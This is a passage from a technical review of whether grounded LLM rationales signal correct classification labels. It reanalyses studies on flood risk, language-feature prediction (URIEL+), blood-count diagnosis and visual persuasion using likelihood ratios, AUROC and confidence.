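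Four other scores measure the content of the rationale. Salient feature coverage is the share of the most informative features, such as elevation or the number of buildings, that the rationale mentions. Feature direction consistency is the share of its statements about high or low values, or about higher or lower risk, that match the data and the researchers' assumptions about flooding. A rationale with no such statements scores 1. The prototype alignment score takes the most similar typical example of the *predicted* class and measures how many of its main features the rationale mentions. The boundary tradeoff score is the share of rationales for borderline squares that explicitly weigh something that increases the risk against something that reduces it.

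Huang and colleagues call these scores diagnostic indicators, not substitutes for accuracy, and their results show why. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini all had an alignment of 1.0000, but their accuracy was between 0.647 and 0.668. About a third of their labels were wrong, and every wrong label had a rationale supporting it. Nor was the model with richer rationales more accurate. GPT-5-mini's rationales included 55% of the salient features, compared with 26% for GPT-4o-mini, and weighed opposing factors 67% of the time on borderline squares, compared with 5%. Yet GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate, at 0.660 against 0.647. These are comparisons between models, so they don't rule out a link between richer rationales and accuracy within one model's predictions.

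The system also tests such a link directly, with a rule that lowers a label by one level if its rationale is hedged or describes lighter damage than the label implies. For GPT-4.1, the rule changed 2.0% of labels and raised F1, averaged over the three classes, by 0.0028 on a scale from 0 to 1. For DeepSeek-R1, it changed 5.1% of labels and lowered F1 by 0.0014. In this system, a mismatch between label and rationale was at best a weak sign that the label was too severe.

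### Whether a score carries over to new data

A bank could choose a method for scoring groundedness by taking whichever did best in a published comparison. Ding and colleagues tested how well that works by running eight automatic scorers on 1,610 items from four datasets. For each item, people had judged whether the cited evidence supports a sentence from a generated answer. The measure was again AUC, which here shows how well a scorer separates supported sentences from unsupported ones. The table gives the results for four of the scorers. BERTScore compares two texts word by word using embeddings, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

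| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on the short claims of AttributedQA but close to guessing on the long answers of LFQA. It was also the best scorer on HAGRID, with an AUC of 0.800. HAGRID's answers are long too, so answer length alone does not explain the model's failure on LFQA. HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, so long evidence may be the problem. No scorer passed the researchers' test, which required staying within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on every dataset.

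The researchers then measured regret, the AUC lost by using the chosen scorer instead of the best one for that dataset. They left out one dataset at a time, picked the scorer with the highest average on the other three, and measured its regret on the one left out. This meant choosing BERTScore for AttributedQA, with a regret of 0.21, and the entailment model for LFQA, with a regret of 0.38. The average regret over the four datasets was 0.172. Using MiniCheck for all four would have reduced it to 0.044.

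That makes MiniCheck the most sensible default among the eight, but the 0.044 partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers identified MiniCheck from the same four datasets. On a separate set of short factual claims, it scored 0.810, while the best scorer reached 0.894. None of the datasets involves choosing a label from neighbours, so the bank would be using any of these scorers on a new kind of data. Ding and colleagues recommend comparing the scorers on a sample of the target data that people have labelled for support. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided the worst failures, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.92. But it cost about 100 times as much, was not always the best, and returned no valid score for 15% of the items, and the bank would need to validate it too.

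### From a grounded rationale to a correct label

Even if the bank found a score that matched human judgements of support perfectly, a grounded rationale could still accompany a wrong label for at least four reasons. The retrieved evidence may be unrepresentative, the rationale may cite only one side of it, the model may give true facts the wrong weight, or the evidence may not meet the label's definition. Checking that the rationale is also consistent with the label does not rule out these errors. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) counts a rationale as valid only if it is both grounded in the image and consistent with the decision, and finds that valid rationales still accompany wrong predictions.

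Unrepresentative evidence is a problem with the search. The bank's store might contain ten messages about charges from shops the customer had never visited, eight of them labelled "fraud". If most of those customers worded their complaints differently, the search could return one of the ten and fill the other four places with ordinary billing questions. The count in the rationale would be true of the five neighbours but misleading about the store, and comparing *r* with *E* could not reveal this. Even evidence that seems sufficient can favour the wrong label. *EviDial* (2026), on models that predict depression, examined 42 cases that the models had all labelled correctly. In six, the evidence was sufficient but pointed to the opposite label, so a model that followed it would have been grounded but wrong.

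A rationale can be one-sided even when the search has worked. The bank's model could write that messages 1 to 4 concern charges and were all labelled "billing", without mentioning the fifth, in which another customer reported a shop she didn't know. The scores for word overlap, sentence support and step-level groundedness all divide by the length of what the model wrote, so leaving out evidence cannot lower them. An LLM judge could detect the omission if its rubric included a check for it. The instructions in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) include a verdict for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. According to the paper, LLM judges use such verdicts less than they should.

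A model that has all the evidence can still give the wrong parts too much weight. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that diagnose the causes of problems in financial records, separates search failures from reasoning failures. The final label was wrong in 15 of the 79 cases (19%) where the search had found sufficient evidence. In a fact-checking example from *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), a system based on GPT-4o rejected a true claim because it gave one misleading document more weight than several supporting ones. Models can also give too much weight to a detail. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examined 100 errors by models trained to write rationales, on items that models trained only on labels got right. In 18% of these errors, the rationale made sense but missed the key point, for instance by focusing on certain words in a news story and ignoring its topic.

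Finally, a fact can be true and relevant but fall short of what the label requires, as the count of "billing" messages would if the bank had a rule that unrecognised charges are fraud. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (Yang, Hammerly and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. Its agents read reference grammars and answer Grambank's questions about a language, citing the grammar to justify their answers. One question about Papuan Malay depends on whether the language has auxiliary verbs that mark aspect, such as whether an action is complete. The agent found the words *suda* ("already"), *masi* ("still") and *blum* ("not yet"), treated them as auxiliaries and coded the feature as present. The words exist and do express aspect, but the grammar classifies them as adverbs, and nothing the agent retrieved showed that they met Grambank's criterion for auxiliaries.

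The example comes from a sample of 180 disagreements between the agents and Grambank, which the researchers checked against the grammars. They also found the opposite error for Ik, a language of Uganda, where the agent coded past tense as absent because no single marker is dedicated to it, although Grambank's instructions don't require one. Other errors began with the search. One question was about object nouns derived from verbs in Japhug, a language of China. The grammar covers these under "object participles", but the agent retrieved sections on other kinds of noun.

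The agents already had a safeguard against such mistakes. The model that reached a conclusion then re-examined it against the collected evidence and could weaken or overturn it. All 180 disagreements remained after that check.

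## Testing the link: a study of language features predicted from neighbours

None of these scores uses the gold label, so testing whether they track correctness requires judging the rationales and checking the predicted labels against the gold labels for the same predictions. The closest example is Wang and colleagues' work on URIEL+, the database of language features. They published enough numbers to work out the link, though they didn't set out to measure it.

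The study tested its system on 1,200 entries with known values, spread evenly over four types of feature and over languages with much, some or little data. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the values 0 and 1, so a model gains little by always giving the more common value. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.465 when the prompt described only the language and 0.909 when it included all the evidence about neighbours and related features. The best conventional method scored 0.821, and a majority vote among the related languages scored 0.770. For about a tenth of the entries, the related languages and the nearby languages voted for different values. Llama scored 0.893 on these, while neither vote scored above 0.538. Llama therefore did more than copy one vote, so its rationales could contain information that a vote lacks.

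### What the annotators judged

Five students with backgrounds in computer science or linguistics annotated 180 of the entries. They first read the same prompts as Llama and gave their own values and confidence. After finishing all 180, they went through the set again with Llama's value and rationale, and marked whether each rationale was consistent with the evidence and the prediction. This yes-or-no verdict mixes groundedness with label consistency. The annotators never saw the gold labels.

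On average, an annotator found a contradiction in 20.9% of the rationales. At least three of the five annotators agreed on a flaw in 30 rationales, and 26 of those had correct labels. The researchers also drew 30 rationales at random from those that no annotator had faulted, and 29 of them had correct labels.

That apparent gap of ten percentage points comes from comparing two extremes, which leaves out every rationale that only one or two annotators faulted. A fair comparison is between the 30 flawed rationales and the other 150, and it requires the total number of wrong labels.

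### Rebuilding the full table

The paper does not give that total, but it can be calculated from the figures for Llama's stated confidence. Llama reported low confidence on 15.6% of the 180 entries, which is 28, and was right on 64.3% of those, which is 18. The same arithmetic gives 76 right out of 79 at medium confidence and 73 out of 73 at high. Llama was therefore right on 167 entries and wrong on 13. Except in the row for flawed rationales, every count in this table was calculated from rounded percentages.

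| | Wrong labels | Right labels | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority found a flaw in the rationale | 4 | 26 | 30 | 86.7% |
| No majority found a flaw | 9 | 141 | 150 | 94.0% |
| Low stated confidence | 10 | 18 | 28 | 64.3% |
| Medium stated confidence | 3 | 76 | 79 | 96.2% |
| High stated confidence | 0 | 73 | 73 | 100% |
| All entries | 13 | 167 | 180 | 92.8% |

Accuracy differed by 7.3 points between predictions with good rationales and those with poor ones, and by 33.7 points between low-confidence predictions and the rest.

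### Measuring a warning sign

A flawed rationale can be treated as a positive result on a test for wrong labels. Annotators flagged the rationales for 4 of the 13 wrong labels as flawed, which gives the test a sensitivity of 31%. They also flagged the rationales for 26 of the 167 right labels, a false-alarm rate of 16%.

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, or how many times more often the warning appears on wrong labels than on right ones. For the flaw flag it is 0.308/0.156, or just under 2. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical testing, calls a test with a ratio of 1 useless because it is positive equally often in sick and healthy people. On the rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio of 1 to 2 means a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease, 2 to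 5 a small one and 5 to 10 a moderate one.

Low stated confidence was a much better sign of a wrong label. It accompanied 10 of the 13 wrong labels (77%) and 18 of the 167 right ones (11%), a likelihood ratio of about 7.

Multiplying the odds of an error by the ratio gives the odds once the warning has appeared. Before anyone looks at a rationale, the odds that one of Llama's labels is wrong are 13 to 167, or about 1 to 13. They rise to 4 to 26 when a majority of readers find fault with the rationale, and to 10 to 18 when confidence is low. A label with a flawed rationale is therefore still far more likely to be right than wrong.

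These figures depend on which confidence levels count as a warning. If medium confidence also counted, the test would catch all 13 errors but would flag 94 correct labels, and the ratio would drop from 7 to 1.8. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that choosing a threshold after seeing the results can make a test look better than it is, especially in small studies. The ratio of 7 may be too high for this reason.

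AUROC, called AUC in the experiments above, does not require choosing a threshold because, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes, it does not depend on any one threshold. Pairing each of the 13 wrong labels with each of the 167 right ones gives 2,171 pairs. The right label had the higher confidence in 1,709 pairs, and the two were tied in 408. Counting ties as half gives confidence an AUROC of (1,709 + 204)/2,171, or 0.88. The flaw flag has only two values, so most of its pairs are ties, and its AUROC is 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

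AUROC also provides a check that calibration alone cannot. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to report their confidence, notes that a model can appear well calibrated by stating its average accuracy for every answer, and therefore reports AUROC as well. If Llama had claimed 93% confidence on all 180 entries, its calibration would have been nearly perfect and its AUROC exactly 0.5.

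### Could the flaw flag be luck?

Suppose the annotators' 30 flags had nothing to do with correctness and fell on the 180 entries at random. On average, they would still land on 30 × 13/180, or about 2.2, of the wrong labels. Fisher's exact test computes how often chance alone would do at least as well as the real flags, by counting the ways to place them:

P(4 or more) = Σₖ₌₄¹³ C(13, *k*) × C(167, 30 − *k*) / C(180, 30) ≈ 0.15,

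where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If one also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, the probability is 0.24. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. For low confidence, the same calculation gives less than one in a million.

The flaw flag is thus not clearly better than chance in this study, but the study was too small to show that it is useless. An approximate 95% interval for its likelihood ratio runs from 0.8 to 4.8, so the flag could be worthless or fairly helpful. The interval for low confidence is 4.2 to 12. If the true rates match those observed, a study would need roughly 75 wrong labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Llama's error rate, that means annotating about 1,000 entries, so the full test set of 1,200 might have been enough.

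### Four languages

The Garo case shows how readers can accept a wrong argument that looks grounded, since no annotator faulted the rationale although the label was wrong. Four of the five related languages and four of the five nearby ones had no implosive consonants (label 0), and both correlated features also supported 0. Llama predicted 1 with medium confidence. According to its rationale, most of the languages supported 0, but the closest ones supporting 1 were closer than those supporting 0, both by family and on the map. The claim about the map was false, because the nearest language supporting 0, Assamese, was 121 km away, and the nearest supporting 1, Nepali Kurux, was 473 km away.

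Both distances were in the prompt, so a careful check of groundedness would have caught this error. Because there were only 13 errors, flagging Garo would have been enough to raise the number caught to 5 and lower the probability of doing so well by chance from 0.15 to about 0.05.

In the opposite case, Anuta, Llama gave the right label but a majority of the annotators faulted its rationale. The question was whether the language assigns nouns to genders unpredictably. Llama answered 0 and accurately reported that most neighbours supported 0 and that the closest relative supporting 0 was more closely related to Anuta than the closest relative supporting 1. It left out that, on the map, the nearest language supporting 1 was nearer than the nearest supporting 0. The annotators had good reason to fault the rationale, because the omitted fact was the main evidence for 1, but that fact did not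 outweigh the evidence for 0.

For Dura, the rationale hardly supports its own label. Most neighbours had the value 0, and the rationale adds only that the closest language, Bujhyal, has the value 1. It ends without explaining which of these facts decided the label. Llama predicted 0, which the scores discussed below imply is correct, though the paper does not give Dura's value. A reader who trusted the rationale over the label would have changed a right answer into a wrong one.

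For Shan, both the label and the rationale failed. The related languages, the nearby languages and the correlated feature all pointed to 0 for lateral obstruents, a class of consonants. Llama answered 1, and its whole rationale was "Insufficient direct evidence".

### A stock phrase

Llama used those three words in 12 of the 60 rationales the researchers examined closely. Eight of the 12 were among the 30 rationales that a majority of annotators had faulted, and these eight included all four with wrong labels. The other 22 faulted rationales made some kind of argument but omitted evidence, misreported it or stopped halfway, and all of their labels were right. Any link between the annotators' flag and wrong labels in this study therefore came from the rationales with the stock phrase.

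The phrase cites no neighbour or feature. It often misdescribes the evidence, since the annotators could usually answer from the same prompt, and for Shan the evidence was unanimous. It makes more sense as a sign that Llama was uncertain. Four of the 12 uses were in rationales that nobody had faulted, and Llama gave low confidence in all four. Of the 12 labels given with the phrase, 4 (33%) were wrong, about the same rate as for low-confidence labels in general (10 of 28, or 36%). The prompt may have encouraged this use, because one of its three sample outputs pairs "Evidence is mixed" with low confidence.

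If the phrase is just another way of writing "low", a reader who already has the confidence field learns little from it. Sixty rationales are too few to be sure of the pattern, and the researchers noticed it only after reading them, so someone would have to test it on new predictions. That test wouldn't need annotators, since a program can search for the three words.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, found a similar fault. A second model audited the written reasons that the first had attached to 1,533 entries, and found that 25.8% failed to justify the recorded choice. The most common fault was claiming that something was absent from the conversation when it was there. Only 7 of the 1,533 reference replies failed the audit, so even if all seven came with failed reasons, over 98% of the failed reasons accompanied an acceptable reply. Few replies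 were bad because a separate step had already checked them, but this also means that a failed reason was almost no help in identifying the bad ones.

### The value Llama predicted

Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.867 and a macro F1 of 0.464 for the 30 faulted rationales. Both scores are possible only if all 26 right answers were 0. F1 is then 0.929 for the value 0 and 0 for the value 1, which averages to 0.464. The annotators' majority answers scored 0.967 and 0.492 on the same entries, which likewise implies that the gold label was 0 for 29 of the 30. The exception was a question about augmentatives (forms meaning a large version of something) in Ewe, which both Llama and the annotators wrongly answered 0.

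Llama therefore answered 1 in only three of the 30 cases with flawed rationales and was wrong each time. It answered 0 in the other 27 and was wrong once. The predicted value alone would have separated the right answers from the wrong ones in this group with one mistake. A flawed rationale for a 0 was no warning of error, because the error rate of 1 in 27 is below Llama's overall rate of 1 in 14. A flawed rationale for a 1 may be a serious warning, but three cases are weak evidence. All three rationales consisted of the stock phrase, so Llama had said the evidence was insufficient and then answered that the language had the feature.

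The overall likelihood ratio of 2 averages over these two situations. At the invented bank, "fraud" might similarly need positive evidence while "billing" is the default, so a weak rationale could mean different things for the two labels. A single figure for all labels would hide this difference.

### How far to trust the annotators

The annotators' verdicts on rationales had a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.415. Wang and colleagues call this moderate and attribute it to the subjectivity of the task. It corresponds to any two annotators agreeing on about 81% of rationales, compared with 67% by chance.

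Kappa is part of the problem because, as *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) notes, it is lower when one verdict dominates. That paper therefore reports Gwet's AC1 as an alternative, on which the annotators here would score about 0.71. Individual verdicts were still quite noisy, however, and random mistakes in a flag usually pull its likelihood ratio towards 1. As Garo suggests, better annotation could well reveal a stronger link than the one in the table.

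The annotators were far better at answering the questions than at judging the rationales. Their majority answers had an F1 of 0.987, which corresponds to about two errors in 180. Their agreement with Llama (kappa 0.831) corresponds to about 13 differing answers, 12 of which would be Llama's errors. Through their own answers, they therefore flagged nearly every wrong label and about one correct one, while through their verdicts on the rationales they flagged four of the wrong labels.

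The annotators didn't have the gold labels, but they had already worked out their own answers, which almost always matched the gold labels. That should have made it easier for them to find fault with the rationale for a wrong label. Yet in the 12 or so cases where the model's label was wrong and most annotators had answered correctly, they faulted only three rationales.

### What the confidence may owe to the rationale

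Llama output its confidence rating (low, medium or high) after its rationale, so the rating could have depended on the rationale's text. The table therefore does not establish that confidence is informative and rationales are not.

Finlay and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a model's stated confidence can estimate. A model that states its confidence before it starts reasoning can only estimate P(*c* = 1 | *x*), where *c* = 1 means a correct answer and *x* is the prompt. This probability is the same for every attempt at a question. A model that states its confidence at the end can estimate P(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), which also takes account of its reasoning *z* and its answer *ŷ*, and so can differ between attempts. Llama's confidence in the URIEL+ study is of the second kind, with the rationale in place of *z*.

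Whether models use what they have written is a question about their internals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looked in a model's activations for signs of the confidence it would later state. Activations just before the answer accounted for only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, and altering them had no effect on it. Activations at a point just after the answer accounted for about 75%. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question in a separate step from producing the answer. That step could draw on a rationale, but the experiment did not test rationales.

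Llama's confidence may be partly a summary of its rationale. It might write "Insufficient direct evidence" and then choose "low" because of those words, or both might come from the same earlier uncertainty. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. An experiment could test this by asking for the value and confidence without a rationale and checking whether the AUROC falls from 0.88. Removing the request for a rationale may also change the labels, as the cell-type experiments showed, so the experiment would have to score the confidence against the new labels.

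The annotation also covers only one model, from 2024. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same 1,200 entries, and it scored 0.885 with all the evidence, slightly below Llama. Nobody annotated its rationales, however. Newer models may write fewer stock phrases, which would remove the only feature of the rationales that was associated with errors in this study.

### Confounds in studies of this kind

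Item difficulty can create a link between rationales and labels without either affecting the other. For Daloa Bété, all ten neighbours and both correlated features indicated that the language has bilabial consonants, such as *p* or *b*. Llama could hardly get the label wrong, and an accurate rationale only had to report that the evidence was unanimous. Choosing the label and writing an accurate rationale both get harder when the evidence conflicts. In a set that mixes easy and hard entries, better rationales would therefore accompany correct labels more often, as with the bank's clear and vague messages, even if a reader could learn nothing more about a given entry from its rationale than from the spread of votes.

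*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which evaluates ways to predict whether AI systems will succeed at particular tasks, shows how large such an effect can be. A method that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUC of 0.715, and one that gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark reached 0.806 without any information about the individual task. The best possible difficulty estimates reached 0.937. The paper's remedy is to compare tasks only within the same benchmark. The equivalent for URIEL+ is to compare good and poor rationales only among entries with the same vote split and predicted value. With 13 errors, most of those groups would contain no errors.

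High accuracy causes this shortage of errors, and better models will make it worse. At 99% accuracy, 180 entries would contain about two errors, too few for any statistical method to reveal much about their rationales. Researchers can choose harder entries to get more errors, but then their results apply only to hard entries.

Llama made only 13 errors, so mistakes in the gold labels also matter. URIEL+ takes some of its values from Grambank, and *Neural models as typologists* (Östling, 2023) cites a check of Grambank's coding. Pairs of coders independently filled in 7,876 entries. They gave the same value for 48% and different values for 7%, and for the rest at least one coder thought there was too little information. The coders therefore disagreed on about 13% of the entries where both gave a value, while Llama differed from the gold label on 7% of its entries. Some of Llama's errors may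 be coders' errors.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that if such mistakes are unrelated to the warning sign, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but, on average, leave the ranking of the methods unchanged, unless the labels are very bad. The 0.88 for confidence and the 0.58 for the flaw flag could therefore both be too low, but confidence would still be ahead. The ranking is less reliable when the mistakes depend on something that also affects the score. The paper mainly studies one such factor, response length, which can influence both a confidence measure and an automatic check of correctness.

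The most direct way to create an artificial link is to show the judge the gold label. This is common in automatic grading. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), for example, gives an LLM judge the correct solution to a statistics problem and has it score a student's answer for correctness, explanation and reasoning in a single prompt. A judge that knows the answer is wrong may look harder for faults in the reasoning, or assume there are some.

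*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 237 solutions to difficult physics problems, written by three leading LLMs. Physicists and other LLMs had helped to identify the first false step, if any, in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. Eight LLMs judged whether each solution contained an error, both with and without seeing the correct answer.

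Having the answer raised the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their sensitivity and their success rate on error-free solutions) from 0.637 to 0.796. The gain in sensitivity came from solutions with wrong answers, where sensitivity rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, it fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance.

The researchers then gave seven of the judges false information about which answers were correct. When they told the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of solutions flagged was 66 points lower than when the judges were told the truth, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. When the researchers instead took sound solutions and presented a wrong answer as the correct one, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed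 the supposed error at a step inside the sound reasoning because it believed the conclusion was wrong.

A study that scores rationales this way uses the gold label twice, once to measure correctness and once in the rationale score. The two measures will then agree even if the rationales contain no information. Wang and colleagues avoided the obvious form of this problem by withholding the gold labels, which is one reason to take their weak result seriously.

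Hiding the answer completely is difficult. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a program deletes the final answer letter from a solution to a multiple-choice question before the judge reads it, but the paper acknowledges that the remaining text may still reveal the answer. A capable judge can also work the answer out, as the URIEL+ annotators did. Using a judge that can't work it out may be no safer, since *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model that cannot tell if an answer is right can reliably assess the reasoning behind it. In retrieval-based classification, the rationale usually names the label. Deleting "billing" from the end of the bank model's output would not hide the label if the previous sentence read "four of the five similar messages were billing".

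## Studies in which wrong labels come with well-grounded rationales

The URIEL+ annotation covered only 13 wrong labels, and its verdicts mixed groundedness with label consistency. Other researchers have scored groundedness separately, in tasks ranging from diagnosing diseases to judging photographs. Only the diagnosis study retrieves evidence for each case. The rest give the model randomly chosen examples, a single image or a whole interview, so their results apply to retrieval-based classification only by analogy.

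### A diagnosis from three retrieved patterns

Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a system that identifies a disease from a routine blood count, which measures haemoglobin, white cells, platelets and so on. They used data from five patients for each of 103 diseases to work out how ten measurements vary together in each disease, then simulated 30 courses of illness per disease. They trained a small neural network to recognise the disease from a simulated course, and it was right on about 94% of test cases.

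A program describes in words which measurements rise and which fall, and a search compares the description with 19 written patterns taken from British clinical guidance. Each pattern gives a class of disease, its typical blood count and a source. The LLM, GPT-4o-mini, receives the three most similar patterns and the network's top three predictions, then writes up to 250 words naming the most likely diagnosis, the alternatives, the supporting evidence and any caveats. It may cite only the retrieved patterns.

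GPT-4o scored 96 of these answers from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The researchers then compared the scores when the network's first guess was right with the scores when it was wrong.

| Quality | Network right (88 cases) | Network wrong (8 cases) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic suitability | 4.15 | 3.13 | 1.02 (0.17 to 1.88) |
| Clinical plausibility | 3.85 | 3.25 | 0.60 (0.19 to 1.01) |
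| Evidential grounding | 3.60 | 3.63 | −0.02 (−0.46 to 0.42) |

Diagnostic suitability fell by one point when the network was wrong, while grounding stayed the same. Feto and colleagues call this a decoupling of grounding from correctness and recommend that operators of such systems monitor the two separately. The advice is sound, but eight cases are too few to show that grounding and correctness are unrelated.

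If the judge had scored just one of the eight wrong cases a point lower, their average grounding score would have been 3.50 instead of 3.63, and the right cases would have looked better grounded. The interval for the difference in grounding also extends to 0.42, which is large relative to how much the scores varied. Grounding scores had a standard deviation of only 0.57, against 1.43 for diagnostic suitability, so 0.42 is 0.74 standard deviations. The gap in diagnostic suitability, which the researchers treat as a clear effect, is 0.71 standard deviations. The data therefore can't rule out that grounding differs by as much, relative to its spread, as diagnostic suitability does.

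### Whose mistakes were they?

The table's columns also divide the cases by whether the network was right. The LLM wrote the rationales and often disagreed with the network, so the columns don't show whether the LLM was right.

The study doesn't report how often the LLM's own first diagnosis was right, but two of its counts give a narrow range. The true disease appeared somewhere in the LLM's answer in 69 of the 96 cases, so its first diagnosis was right in at most 69. The LLM agreed with the network in 72 cases, and at most eight of those agreements were on a wrong disease, so its first diagnosis was right in at least 64. If the researchers matched disease names in the same way for both counts, the LLM's first diagnosis was wrong in 27 to 32 cases.

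The network was wrong in only eight cases, so at least 19 of the LLM's wrong diagnoses must be in the "network right" column, where they make up more than a fifth of the cases. Comparing cases by whether the LLM's own diagnosis was right would have answered the question directly, with about 30 errors instead of eight.

All but two of the 96 answers cited retrieved evidence, so at least 25 of the LLM's wrong diagnoses came with a citation. A program that checked only for citations would have approved nearly all of the wrong diagnoses.

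Grounding may even have caused some of the errors. According to Feto and colleagues, the LLM's main failure was dropping a correct guess from the network because the retrieved patterns supported another disease. Nineteen patterns can't describe 103 diseases individually, so for many patients the search had no pattern for the correct disease. The best-grounded answer was then a different disease, and the LLM had less evidence to cite if it kept the network's correct guess. Grounding is probably a poor sign of correctness in such a system, or even a sign of error. It might be a better sign of correctness where the search covers every label, as it presumably would at the invented bank.

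### Patients who get better and worse at random

How often this happens in a real clinic is another matter, because the patients were simulated. The simulation follows the equation

d*x*/d*t* = −0.5*x* + *W* tanh(*x*),

where *x* holds the ten measurements, centred on zero, and *W* describes how they influence one another in a given disease. The function tanh flattens large values and changes sign when its input does. If every value in *x* changes sign, the whole right-hand side does too, so the illness follows the same course upside down. The starting values are random and equally likely to be above or below zero. For every simulated patient whose haemoglobin falls, another with the same disease is therefore equally likely to have haemoglobin that rises by the same amount, with all the other measurements reversed as well.

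The neural network can cope with this because it trains on both versions. The LLM only gets a description of what rose and what fell, and the search compares that description with patterns from real medicine, where anaemia means low haemoglobin. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated directions do not always match real illness, but the equation implies a stronger limitation, that the directions show which measurements move together but not which way any of them moves in a given disease. Many of the retrieved patterns must therefore have been irrelevant. The study is a reasonable demonstration of what an LLM does with misleading evidence, but its error rates don't apply to patients.

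The judge's prompt also included the true diagnosis, which a reader would not have. Yeadon and colleagues found with physics solutions that judges who know the answer find more fault with reasoning that reaches a different one. This could account for some of the gap in plausibility, so the 0.60 is weak evidence that a doctor without the answer would find the wrong diagnoses less plausible. The same bias should also have lowered the grounding scores of wrong diagnoses, but there is no sign that it did, which makes the flat result for grounding slightly more credible. No clinician checked the scores.

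### True of the image, wrong about the label

In the blood-count system, evidence for the right label was often missing. A model can also have all the relevant evidence, describe it accurately and still misjudge what it implies. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* studies LLMs that accept images and must decide whether an image persuasively conveys a message. The models do not search for evidence, since the image itself is the evidence.

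One image paired with the message "Make coffee at home" shows a well-equipped kitchen. A model labelled the image persuasive because it contains a coffee machine. The machine is there and supports the label, but the human raters' votes made the gold label "unpersuasive". The researchers call this a message-relevance shortcut, in which the model treats anything in the image related to the message as proof that the image persuades. The invented bank's model could make a similar mistake by labelling a message "billing" merely because it mentions a charge.

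The researchers trained four small models on rationales that larger models had written for images with known labels, then tested the small models on about 206 new images, split almost evenly between the two labels. LLM judges checked whether each rationale was grounded in the image and consistent with the model's answer. Their prompts did not include the gold label. Accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 75.7%, label consistency from 98.2% to 99.7%, and groundedness from 73.6% to 81.9%.

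These averages are enough to calculate the minimum share of wrong labels that had good rationales. One of the models, LLaVA, mislabeled 27.5% of cases, but only 0.3% of its rationales were inconsistent with their labels, so at least about 99% of its wrong labels came with a rationale that supported them. The minimum is above 90% for all four models.

The minimum for groundedness is lower. The judge found 18.7% of LLaVA's rationales ungrounded. Even if all of those accompanied wrong labels, 8.8% of all predictions would still be wrong with a grounded rationale, which is about a third of the wrong labels. If groundedness were unrelated to correctness, 81% of wrong labels would have grounded rationales, the same as for right labels. The averages are consistent with any share from about a third upwards, so they don't show how strongly groundedness is linked to correctness.

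The real figure is probably well above the minimum, because the judge was stricter than people. It rejected 53 of 300 other rationales, but a majority of three human annotators accepted 33 of those 53. The annotators considered 90% of the 300 grounded, compared with 82% for the judge.

The study also shows how training affects accuracy and groundedness. This table gives the results for two of the models. The "answers only" version was rewarded for right answers, regardless of its rationales.

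| Model | Training | Accuracy | Grounded rationales | Consistent rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 55.2% | 52.4% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Answers only | 71.5% | 53.9% | 89.6% |
| Gemma | Rationales and answers | 75.7% | 80.4% | 99.4% |
| Qwen | None | 61.9% | 68.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen | Answers only | 70.8% | 86.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen | Rationales and answers | 75.1% | 81.9% | 99.1% |

Rewarding Gemma for right answers raised its accuracy by 16 points but barely changed its groundedness. The version trained on rationales was only 4 points more accurate than the version rewarded for right answers, but its groundedness was 27 points higher. Among the Qwen versions, the one that wrote the best-grounded rationales was not the most accurate.

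These comparisons don't show whether any one version is wrong more often when its rationale is ungrounded, but they suggest that the answer could change from version to version. A bank that has measured how far to trust grounded rationales would be wise to measure it again after every update.

Persuasiveness is also unusually subjective. The raters' original scores agreed only slightly better than chance (0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers kept only images on which at least three quarters of the votes matched. Even on those images, about one vote in eight differed from the gold label. Some of the "wrong" labels with grounded rationales may therefore match the opinion of a minority of raters.

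### Features that tell labels apart

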